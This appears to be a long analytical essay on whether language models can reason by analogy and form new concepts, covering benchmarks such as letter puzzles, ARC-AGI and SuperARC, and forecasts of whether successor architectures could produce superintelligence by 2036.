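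Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell devised puzzles that test the ability to find analogies and require almost no knowledge of the world. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? The usual answer is i j k m, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. Someone who noticed only that the last letter became e might answer i j k e. Harder versions require the solver to see the parts differently. To apply the same change to i i j j k k l l, the solver has to treat each pair as a single item. The same change turns "cold cool warm" into "cold cool hot".

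A language model has seen the alphabet countless times, so it might solve the easy versions from memory. Researchers therefore shuffle the letters. In one experiment, the shuffled alphabet began like this:

x y l k w b f z t n j r

If x y l k becomes x y l w, then f z t n should become f z t j, because j follows n in the shuffled alphabet. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer f z t o. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so x y l k becomes x y l b and f z t n becomes f z t r. The relation is the same kind as before, but knowing the usual order no longer helps. The shuffle also adds a step, since the solver has to find a letter in an unfamiliar list and count along from it.

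### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which compared GPT-3 with 57 students on letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were about 1.8 times the students', which would mean a 64% chance on a puzzle that half the students solved. GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students at filling in the missing entry in a grid of digits, although the best student got every grid right. The researchers had invented the digit puzzles for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. Webb and his colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without specific training.

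Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, answered that these methods could not establish such an ability, and showed that GPT-3 did worse with a shuffled alphabet. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger comparison with altered alphabets. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that their 136 human participants averaged 75.3%, against 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell also moved the blank in the digit grids and replaced the digits with symbols. They found the models brittle on most of the variations, but did not test models trained to reason step by step.

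The original team suspected that counting was the problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, let GPT-4 run code, which it used to look up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet. It then did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The version with code was tested on only 60 puzzles at each level of difficulty. The code only supplied the positions, and GPT-4 still had to work out the rule itself. GPT-4 alone therefore failed a test that it passed as part of a very simple system, and the reason had little to do with analogy.

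Long and colleagues gave the same shuffled alphabet to five newer models in 2026, with 600 puzzles at each level:

| Model | Moves of one place | Moves of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored on the harder level in the earlier experiment by Webb and colleagues. That score is easy to beat, since the participants were paid $3 to solve puzzles online and had ten minutes at most. But GPT-5.4 also scored far above the 75.3% that participants in Lewis and Mitchell's study averaged on its puzzles, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

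On the harder level, the weaker models Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 repaired only 3% and 7% of sequences that contained one wrong letter. A model that fully understood the order of the letters should be able to use it to repair a sequence as well as to extend one. The results also call for caution because newer models may have trained on the puzzles and this particular alphabet, which have been online for years. Long and colleagues suggest testing other shuffles, which would be easy.

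Even so, the results pose a problem for the argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) that models seem to reason because they reproduce patterns of reasoning from human texts. That may well describe how the models learned. But a pattern that still works when someone changes the order of the alphabet is abstract, and applying an abstract pattern to new material is what Gentner means by analogy.

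### Whether success survives small changes

Mitchell has since argued more broadly, in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, that models do well on a problem and then fail on a slightly different one. In one of her examples, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Mitchell reports that all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals.

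Mitchell also suspects that memorisation inflates some scores. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training stopped, but much worse on later ones.

Both findings are about models that are now old, and newer ones differ a lot in how brittle they are. In the letter puzzles, GPT-5.4's score fell by less than two percentage points when the moves were two places instead of one, while GLM-5.3's fell by about half. But six simple letter rules are a narrow test, and a model that handles them might still get a word problem wrong because of an irrelevant detail.

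### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the best-known test of abstraction in AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, the change might fill every enclosed shape with yellow or move the largest object to the bottom. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising rules should not help much.

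For years, language models did very badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public practice puzzles, but the scored puzzles were different.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. The released version of o3 scored about 3%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%.

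ARC-AGI-3, the video-game version from March 2026, drops the examples. The system has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything scores very low. When it launched, the leading models scored below 1%.

That launch score is a poor guide to what systems can do in December 2026, because companies have released several stronger models since then. It is also low partly by design. The test's makers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so models always do badly on a new version at first. How long they continue to do badly is more informative. Models took about five years to do well on the first version and less than one year on the second. It is reasonable to expect them to do well on the third too, but that would not show that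 they have no other weaknesses.

### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite trend, with newer models doing worse. The test is meant to measure abstraction without using human intelligence as the standard, and uses compression as a sign of understanding. For example, "Write 01 fifty times" is much shorter than the hundred digits it produces, so whoever wrote it must have found the pattern.

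In one test, models were given 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. A correct formula earns up to one point, depending on how well it compresses the sequence. A list of the positions of the ones earns at most a tenth of a point, and a plain copy at most a hundredth. The final score is the average. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 by listing positions every time. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 all scored zero.

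These zeros are hard to interpret. A zero means that every answer was wrong, but a model that copied each sequence would have scored about 0.008, as several weaker models did. The newer models may have tried to find real formulas and failed, or the experiment may have handled their answers badly. We can't tell from the score whether they attempted abstraction at all.

The scoring has other problems. Copying is often the best possible answer, because there are too few short descriptions for most sequences to have one. Among sequences of zeros and ones of a given length, fewer than one in 500 has a description, also in zeros and ones, that is at least ten digits shorter. How much this matters depends on how many of the test sequences contain a real pattern. The researchers also based the ranking on sequences of zeros and ones because they suspected that models had memorised many sequences of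 whole numbers, on which the models did much better. Only the researchers' own method gets a perfect score, and it does so by design.

Hector Zenil, who led the team, takes a milder view in a Nautilus interview, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He says models mostly patch together things they have seen before, but that, to his surprise, the people who expect more data and pattern matching to produce general intelligence are "more right than I believed at the beginning". He accepts that AI has solved old mathematical problems creatively, but credits systems that connect a language model to symbolic tools, which are still LLM systems.

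### Originary ideas

Solving an analogy puzzle requires applying a relation the solver already understands, such as "next in order". The stronger sceptical claim is that models cannot learn a relation or concept that is absent from their training data.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between getting an idea "originarily" and getting it by copying. Someone who gets an idea originarily comes up with it themselves, even if another person had it first. For example, a child might work out that adding two numbers in either order gives the same total. Benson-Tilsen thinks children learn mostly this way and language models do not, and he regards this as the ability that matters for general intelligence.

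The distinction usefully separates how someone gets an idea from whether anybody had it before, but it also makes the claim difficult to test. A model that explains a known concept well may have worked out the explanation or copied it from its training data, which usually contains the concept many times over. Only a new idea is clear evidence that the model worked something out, because it could not have copied that idea. Benson-Tilsen himself says that novelty implies originariness.

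By that standard, the mathematical results of 2026 count against the strongest form of the claim, because their crucial steps did not appear in any earlier text. A defender could fairly reply that a step in a proof is not a concept, but this makes the claim narrower than the one Benson-Tilsen made in 2025, when he also cited poor performance on new tasks in general.

Benson-Tilsen also complains that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing. Demski cited in response the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a human learner receives. With some changes to the design and more passes over the same text, transformers reached about the ability of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. This shows that some of the extra data is unnecessary, but not that a model can pick up a new concept from a handful of examples, as people often do.

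### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

Critics often say that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between examples they have seen. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* points out that, in the strict mathematical sense, this is almost never true of data with many dimensions. The philosopher Toby Ord offers sceptics a better version of the idea in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), which adds a third way to generalise.

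Suppose all the known examples lie along a straight line on a sheet of paper. Interpolation means making predictions for points between the examples, and extrapolation means making them for points further along the line. Hyperpolation means making them for points on the sheet anywhere off the line.

Ord shows that this can work. A lamp with a round shade throws a curved patch of light on a nearby wall. In suitable units, the edge of the patch follows the formula √(x² + 1). The 1 looks arbitrary, but if it is the square of the lamp's distance from the wall, y, the formula becomes √(x² + y²), which describes a cone. The cone is simpler than the curve, and it predicts where the light will fall on a wall at any other distance. An observer can find this new dimension by asking what simpler shape the data could be a slice of.

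Ord thought in 2024 that weakness at hyperpolation was limiting the creativity of AI systems. One piece of evidence was that general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. That evidence no longer holds, but Ord's distinction is still useful. The Jacobian counterexample fits his pattern, since Tao explains its complicated formula in three variables as a slice of something simpler, the multiplication of polynomials. But people found much of that explanation afterwards, and nobody knows whether Claude Fable used anything like it.

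One of Ord's own examples, software that turns a photograph into a short video, suggests that machines could learn to hyperpolate. The photograph shows only one moment, so the software has to predict along a dimension, time, that is missing from its input. It does this well because it has trained on many pairs of still images and the videos that followed. Developers could likewise train a model on many cases in which adding a dimension made a problem simpler.

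The other example is evolution, which produced eyes and wings from single-celled life. In Ord's account, mutations in DNA can specify a body unlike any that has existed, and the environment then tests whether it works. A language model can easily do the equivalent of the first step, because it can write any text, including the definition of a concept that nobody has used. The hard part is recognising a good concept among countless useless ones. Concept formation therefore looks much like choosing research questions, where models also produce candidates more easily than they judge them.

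### A fixed net of concepts

Yuan Cao objects that a language model, unlike a person, does not keep changing its network of concepts after training. Cao told Transformer that a model is like a very dense net, and that more data and more weights make the holes smaller but never remove them. People can add a new concept to their network as they think and connect it to others. Cao suggests that this may be how our ancestors arrived at concepts such as number and entropy.

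Because its weights are fixed, a model cannot store a new concept in them while it is in use. But people also introduce concepts by writing them down. A mathematician can define a new kind of object in one sentence and use its name for the next fifty pages. A model can also write a definition and rely on it in everything it writes afterwards. The definition is lost when the conversation ends unless the system saves it or a developer retrains the model on it. Cao's argument therefore shows that a model without either of these cannot keep a new concept, but it doesn't show that the model cannot form one.

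Cao's company has tried to show the advantage of combining a language model with a symbolic method. An engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested layers of scales like those on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design that they thought looked passable. Scientists have published work on such structures for decades, so neither answer shows that a system formed a new concept, and the example mainly shows how hard it is to find a fair test.

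### Could a small model discover zero?

One way around this difficulty is to remove a concept from the training data and see whether a model reinvents it. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this with zero in *Nothing from Something*. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, with only the digits 1 to 9 on the left. The symbol 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 or 20. They then tested the models on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

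The main model had 124 million weights, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. One version first learned English from text without digits or mathematical symbols, so this early training included no written arithmetic. No version learned to handle zero, and neither did two larger models with about a billion weights each.

A few examples changed this quickly. With 64 problems involving zero among the 10,000, the model already trained on English got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples as a model with no English training. When the researchers removed other digits in turn, the models did best without a digit from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst without 0 or 9. This suggests that they were filling in a missing digit from its neighbours, which is much harder at the ends of the range.

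This does not prove that large models cannot form concepts. The small models had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought, so they could not write down that taking three from three leaves nothing. None of the answers in their thousands of training examples began with 0, so they also learned to give 0 almost no probability in that position, even when it was correct. In a problem like 2 + 6 + 0, the model had to guess what an unexplained symbol meant, which is a different task from inventing the concept.

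The experiment had no human comparison, and a fair one would be difficult to arrange. The Babylonians used a symbol for an empty place long before Brahmagupta described zero as a number in 628, a gap that Zeng and colleagues put at more than 24 centuries. Most people in history would probably also have failed to extend arithmetic to zero without a hint.

The result does show that a model can fit its data very well without arriving at the concept that would complete them. A larger model might have the same problem, but it could also reason in writing and check its ideas. Nobody can repeat the test on an existing leading model, because its training text is full of zeros. Researchers would have to remove the concept of zero from trillions of tokens and retrain the model, which would be very expensive. They could more easily remove a rarer concept, such as groups in algebra, and train a medium-sized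 model that reasons before it answers.

### Where new concepts come from

*Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) proposes that people form new concepts when their old ones make a problem too laborious to solve. Combining old concepts at random is not enough to produce one such as zero. John Napier found long multiplications tedious, so he invented logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers by hand takes 49 single-digit multiplications, but with a table of logarithms it takes three look-ups and an addition. Similarly, mathematicians developed the concept of a group after repeatedly failing to find a formula for equations of the fifth degree.

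Aenugu argues that a new concept is worth looking for when finding it and using it to solve the problem would take less effort than carrying on without it. People reach that point quickly because they have poor memories and get bored. A system that can run thousands of copies for days may never reach it. It can solve the problem with the concepts it already has, but then nobody learns anything that makes the next problem easier.

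The 17-million-line Riemann proof fits this worry rather well, but the five-page paper on invariant subspaces does not. Companies also have a reason to prefer systems that find short solutions, because computing costs money. Aenugu suspects that forming new concepts may require changes in architecture, but calls the question of whether language models can form them "still open".

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

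In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern proposed a way to search deliberately for new ideas, in response to Patel's question about why models that know so much had discovered so little. Gwern suggests that people keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes connect ideas from distant parts of memory. Language models, by contrast, do nothing until someone prompts them.

The proposed system would run a loop in the background:

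1. It picks two concepts at random from a large store.
2. One model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious, such as a shared structure or a problem that one could solve for the other.
3. A second model rates the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system adds the best results to the store, where they can combine with other concepts later.

The search only needs to consider pairs at first, because a useful pair can be treated as one concept and then combined with a third. But a store of a million concepts contains about 500 billion pairs, so even at one cent per pair a full search would cost $5 billion, and almost all the pairs would be worthless. Gwern guesses that the background search might take up to 20 times as much computing as ordinary use, and few customers would pay for that to get an occasional insight.

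Luria's discovery suggests a cheaper version. He already had a problem in mind when he saw the slot machine, so he was not comparing random pairs. A system that compared one problem with each of a million concepts would need only a million comparisons, costing $10,000. But its critic would have to be very accurate, because if it wrongly passed one analogy in every thousand, a researcher would have about a thousand false leads to check.

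Attempts to build the undirected loop have been small. *Daydream // Residue* (2026) is a hobby project that samples saved notes, articles and its own earlier output, and looks for the same mechanism under different names in unrelated fields. A separate evaluation step filters the results, and most runs produce nothing. Larger systems use parts of the idea. Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and ranks them against one another, but a person gives it the goal. Si and colleagues generated and ranked research ideas in a similar way, and the ideas looked better before the experiments than after them, as we would expect with a weak critic.

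### Whether the results of 2026 contain a new concept

The best evidence of a distant analogy is probably the case Farmer documented, in which a model matched a structure from work on gravitational waves to one astronomers use to map mass. This is an analogy in Gentner's sense because the mathematical relations carried over while the subjects differed. One case is weak evidence of how often models find such matches, but it shows that models can find analogies outside letter puzzles.

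The strongest candidate for an original idea in the Riemann proof is Claude's chain of √X theta lifts. Alpöge thinks highly of it, but he worked on the proof and works for Anthropic, so his opinion is not independent. Outsiders cannot judge how original the idea is without a readable version. Tao describes the Jacobian counterexample as familiar algebra arranged in a way that specialists had overlooked. Both are new connections between existing ideas. No published account credits a model with a concept that mathematicians have named and begun to use elsewhere, as they did with groups.

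It may be too early to expect a recognized example of a language model forming an important new concept. Évariste Galois developed his theory of groups around 1830, but it wasn't published until 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to make it central to their subject. If a model had formed an equally important concept in 2026, its readers might not yet know how important it was.

Aenugu's account suggests a test that would not take decades. A good concept makes many problems easier to solve, including some that nobody had in mind when it arose. Researchers could give a model a large collection of proofs in Lean, ask for new definitions, and measure how much these shorten the proofs of theorems the model has not seen. A computer could check the result, so developers could also use it as a reward in training. The model might still return definitions it remembered from textbooks, and short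 proofs are not always the ones people find illuminating. But at least in mathematics, the ability to form useful concepts may be much easier to check than it looks.

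## Whether a new architecture could arrive in time

Aenugu suspects that language models may need a different architecture before they can form new concepts, and other sceptics blame the current design for weaknesses in planning or learning. If they are right, today's language models will not become superintelligent, but a better architecture could still produce superintelligence by 2036. To rule that out, a sceptic must also argue that a successor will take more than ten years to arrive and mature.

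A successor architecture is a design different enough from today's language models that sceptics would not call it a language model. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists technological shifts of this kind as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models trained on more data, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

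In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how long a successor architecture might take to arrive. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for predicting how much longer something will last when we know only how long it has lasted so far.

Alexander explains the rule with geysers in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If a sign says a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, the geyser is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because a visitor would need to have arrived at the very end of a very long wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

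The formula behind this assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the thing's lifetime. If it has lasted t years, it will end within s more years only if at least t/(t + s) of its life is already over. Since every point in its life is equally likely to be the present, the chance of that is 1 − t/(t + s), which simplifies to:

s/(t + s)

For the geyser that erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of an eruption in the next 60 minutes is 60/70, or about 86%.

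The transformer dates from 2017, so t is 9. The formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within 3 years and about 53% within ten. Alexander dates modern deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to 2010. That makes t 16, and the chance is then 25% within about 5 years and about 38% within ten. He points out that people who think language models will suffice expect human-level AI in roughly the same three to five years. So even if human-level AI requires a new paradigm, it may not arrive much later.

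### Testing the estimate

Alexander picked the landmarks by hand, and the result depends heavily on which one a sceptic thinks the next advance has to match. His list includes three others that the formula could use:

| Landmark | 25% chance of an equal advance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 8 months | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 16 months | 71% |
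| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 38% |
| Multilayer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 20 years | 14% |

To use the formula, a sceptic therefore has to say how much of the current design is wrong. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. The list also leaves out important inventions, such as the convolutional neural network. LeCun built it in the late 1980s, and it still powers phone cameras and medical scans, as Dina (2026) notes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

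The estimate for the transformer also rests on a single number, its age, so the range is very wide, with a 10% chance that nothing as important will appear before 2107. The list is of limited use for checking this estimate, because most of its entries added to earlier ones instead of replacing them. A transformer, for example, is itself a deep network and contains multilayer perceptrons.

Alexander recommends Lindy's Law only "in conditions of true ignorance". He considers the objection that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next one should take longer. He replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula predicts.

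Growth in the number of researchers could greatly shorten the wait for a new architecture. If that number has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, and the next big idea takes as much total work as has been done since the transformer, that work would take about 2.7 years instead of nine. These assumptions are only illustrative, and Alexander gives no data showing that growth in research usually offsets growing difficulty.

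The number of AI researchers could also grow without more of them looking for a successor. Alexander himself argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. Much of the growing workforce would then be improving the current design. But he may overstate the companies' reluctance. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

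### From invention to use

A new architecture takes time to deploy after it is invented. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. If a successor also took five years to develop, someone would have to invent it by 2031 for it to be in use by 2036. The formula gives a 36% chance of an advance as big as the transformer by 2031, and a 24% chance of one as big as deep learning.

Alexander replies that developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and that companies have now built the computing power a successor would need. The startup Ineffable Intelligence, for example, did not have to build its own data centres. It is pursuing superintelligence without language models and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

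A new design needs more than computing power. Models that learn about the physical world need first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text. The publication Transformer reports that startups pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. A successor might also run poorly on existing chips, which suit transformers well.

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun recalls that almost every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing that deep learning helped. But he also says that an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and that deep learning was one of the slow cases. Companies adopt a method quickly once it clearly works, so most of the delay comes before that point.

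Alexander expects this stage to be short too. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already had, and progress would then continue from where it stopped. This assumes that at least one of those alternatives would work at scale.

### World models that ignore detail

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It is meant to let a system learn from video and other sensory data, predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan.

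Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. If the hand lets go, the pen will fall, but nobody can tell in which direction. A language model can handle uncertainty by giving every possible token a probability. That isn't practical for images, since even a black-and-white picture of 100 × 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions.

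A JEPA therefore predicts a simplified description of what comes next. An encoder, f, turns an observation x into a list of numbers, and a predictor, g, uses those numbers and an action a to predict the numbers for the next observation. Training reduces the difference between these two quantities:

g(f(x_t), a_t) and f(x_(t+1))

The description can record that the pen has fallen and leave out which way it fell. But the encoder can also make every prediction correct by giving every scene the same description, which makes the predictions useless. This is called collapse. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) discourages it by making the descriptions follow a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction, which is impossible if they are all the same.

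Once trained, the system can compare possible actions by predicting the result of each. LeCun also wants several levels of description, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail. Someone planning a trip to Paris, for example, thinks about getting to the airport, not about each muscle movement on the way.

The results so far are promising but narrow. LeWAM succeeded on 89.7% of tasks involving physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On longer tasks, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9%. It also planned 32 times as fast. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move specific objects on command, though it hadn't seen them before. These are useful advances in robotics, but they don't test whether a JEPA could do research.

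LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports that he hopes for industrial uses in 2027 but has also indicated there may be no product for about five years. Those dates are only for products, and he thinks superintelligence still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He has worked on the problem for more than 15 years and says the first ten were essentially a failure because he was trying to predict pixels.

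FutureSearch puts the median date for AMI's first public release at March 2028, and gives an AMI model a 21% chance of beating the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. FutureSearch admits to believing in language models, which may have affected these numbers, but by the summer AMI had published only theory papers and no model that outsiders could test.

Other companies build world models that do generate images. Oliver Cameron, who runs one such company, Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Language models took seven years to get from GPT-2 to the systems of 2026. At the same pace, world models would reach a comparable stage around 2033, although the shortage of suitable video could slow them down.

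### Learning from experience alone

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build superintelligence with reinforcement learning and no human data, so that the system discovers its own knowledge and isn't limited to what people have written.

One basic method is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things are likely to go from each situation s. After an action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, it updates the estimate (in the simplest version, which values later rewards as much as immediate ones):

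V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + V(s′) − V(s))

The number α controls how much a program learns from one step. Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning a game at 50%, makes a move, and then estimates it at 70%. If α is 0.1 and the move brings no immediate reward, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. It can therefore learn from every move without waiting for the game to end.

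AlphaZero is the best evidence for this approach. Several of Silver's new colleagues also worked with him on AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. But winning is much harder to define in scientific research or politics than in a game.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The closest thing to a timetable is Transformer's report that the company has no product yet and probably won't have one for quite some time.

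Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning throughout their lives. They told Sequoia Capital they are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. Sutton thinks the tendency of new learning to erase old knowledge is "totally curable". Javed objects to relying on human-built simulators, because people then have to notice and correct every mistake in them. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go. A working system of this kind would remove one of the main objections to language models, but this is still a research goal.

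### Hybrids with symbolic reasoning

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit rules. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into a program with hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow its reasoning, but the program lacked any expertise that the doctors couldn't put into words.

Hybrids use a language model for that kind of knowledge and add a symbolic part that handles explicit concepts and rules. This should make reasoning more reliable and, in Yuan Cao's version, let the system change its network of concepts after training. Marcus has defended hybrids for years. In an earlier exchange with Alexander, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered the title question "Probably so."

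Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 and markets a system for generating scientific hypotheses and designing experiments. Its butterfly-wing design is weak evidence, since Claude produced something similar. Language models using the proof checker Lean have achieved far more, and they too combine a neural network with exact symbolic rules. If sceptics mean this kind of hybrid, the successor already exists, at least in mathematics. But they may mean a system that revises its own concepts, and nobody has shown one that clearly outperforms a language model. Cao's company has given no date for superintelligence.

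### Brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes thinks superintelligence will probably come from algorithms more like those of the human brain. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he describes a system that learns a model of the world and uses reinforcement learning throughout, not just as a final stage of training. He expects it to differ even from deep learning. The system is meant to learn continually, which he thinks language models cannot come to do by imitating people.

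The human brain shows that some design of this kind can produce general intelligence. Byrnes also estimates that a brain does fewer calculations per second than a single good graphics chip, so the right algorithm might need no more computing power than GPT-4, and possibly far less. If so, developers could use it soon after inventing it.

There are no results to assess, partly because Byrnes keeps some of his ideas private, believing that publishing them could bring dangerous AI closer. This is reasonable if he is right, but it means other researchers cannot test his claims. He gives no date for when such a system might arrive.

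Alexander's formula gives brain-like AI only a 14% chance of arriving within ten years if the multilayer perceptron is the last landmark it would share with language models. But the perceptron's age is a poor guide to how close researchers are to understanding the brain's algorithms, so the low figure is not good evidence against Byrnes.

### How many ideas are missing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to human-level AI "with some innovation". But he also sees a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, according to Transformer. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026) that continual learning was one unsolved problem.

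Suppose there is a 50% chance that an idea is missing, as Hassabis estimates, and that it would be a single idea about as important as the transformer. Alexander's formula gives a 47% chance that nobody finds it within ten years. The chance that an idea is missing and stays missing until 2036 is then 0.5 × 0.47, or about 24%.

The necessary ideas are much less likely to arrive within a decade if two are missing rather than one. If ideas of this size arrived at a steady average rate of one every nine years, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − e^(−10/9), or 67%, and the chance of at least two would be 1 − e^(−10/9)(1 + 10/9), or about 30%. Hassabis was talking about human-level AI, and superintelligence may require more.

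Byrnes doubts that anyone can be very confident about AI over a decade. He wrote in 2023 that people who expect language models to fall short could be fairly sure that AI would not transform the world that year, and probably not the next. But he thought 10 or 20 years was more than enough time for researchers to invent a new technique, improve it and scale it up. The transformer did not exist in 2016, so the history of large language models is shorter than the ten years a sceptic has to predict.

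This means that even a correct argument against language models gives little reason to be confident that superintelligence is more than ten years away. But it doesn't show that a successor is likely by 2036, and Byrnes says only "Maybe, maybe not."

In a June 2026 update, Byrnes stood by this view but regretted the word "plateau". Chess programs keep getting better at chess without learning to do anything else, and he thinks language models could likewise keep improving while still lacking some crucial abilities. More successes in mathematics would therefore not prove him wrong or make a successor to language models less likely.

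### What would still count as a language model

People may disagree about whether a new system is a successor to language models or just another one. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a world model that generates images, video and 3D scenes. But it is also a transformer, trained partly on text, that generates what comes next from what it has seen. Someone who blames the transformer for the failings of language models would not see Atlas as a new start, while someone who blames training only on text might.

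A commenter on Byrnes's post distinguishes three things people could mean when they say that language models will never reach human-level AI:

- The current kind of model will never get there just by becoming larger.
- A transformer that learns to predict text will never get there, but one with a different kind of training might.
- A language model based on a transformer will never get there, but one with another architecture or training process might.

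If a language model is any network that first learns to predict text, one with a completely new internal design still counts, but Silver's agent does not. Systems that combine a language model with other models are harder to classify. LeCun told Gamble that language will become "an interface to a system that thinks", and AMI's chief executive describes world models as complementary to language models. A superintelligence in 2036 might use a world model to plan and a language model to read, write and program. Calling it an LLM system would be accurate but would overstate the language model's role if the world model did most of the thinking.

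A language model might also invent its successor. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that a model could discover how to achieve continual learning "because it's a researcher", even if scaling alone never produced it. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks going beyond the current paradigm will be too hard for language models. If one did, the new system would not be a language model merely because a language model had designed it.

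Language models could help create a superintelligence without becoming superintelligent themselves. Suppose two people bet on whether a language model will be superintelligent by the end of 2036, and in 2035 a team of language models designs a superintelligence that learns entirely from experience. The person who bet against it would have a good claim to have won, but would have been wrong to tell a government or an employer that there was no need to prepare for superintelligence before 2036.

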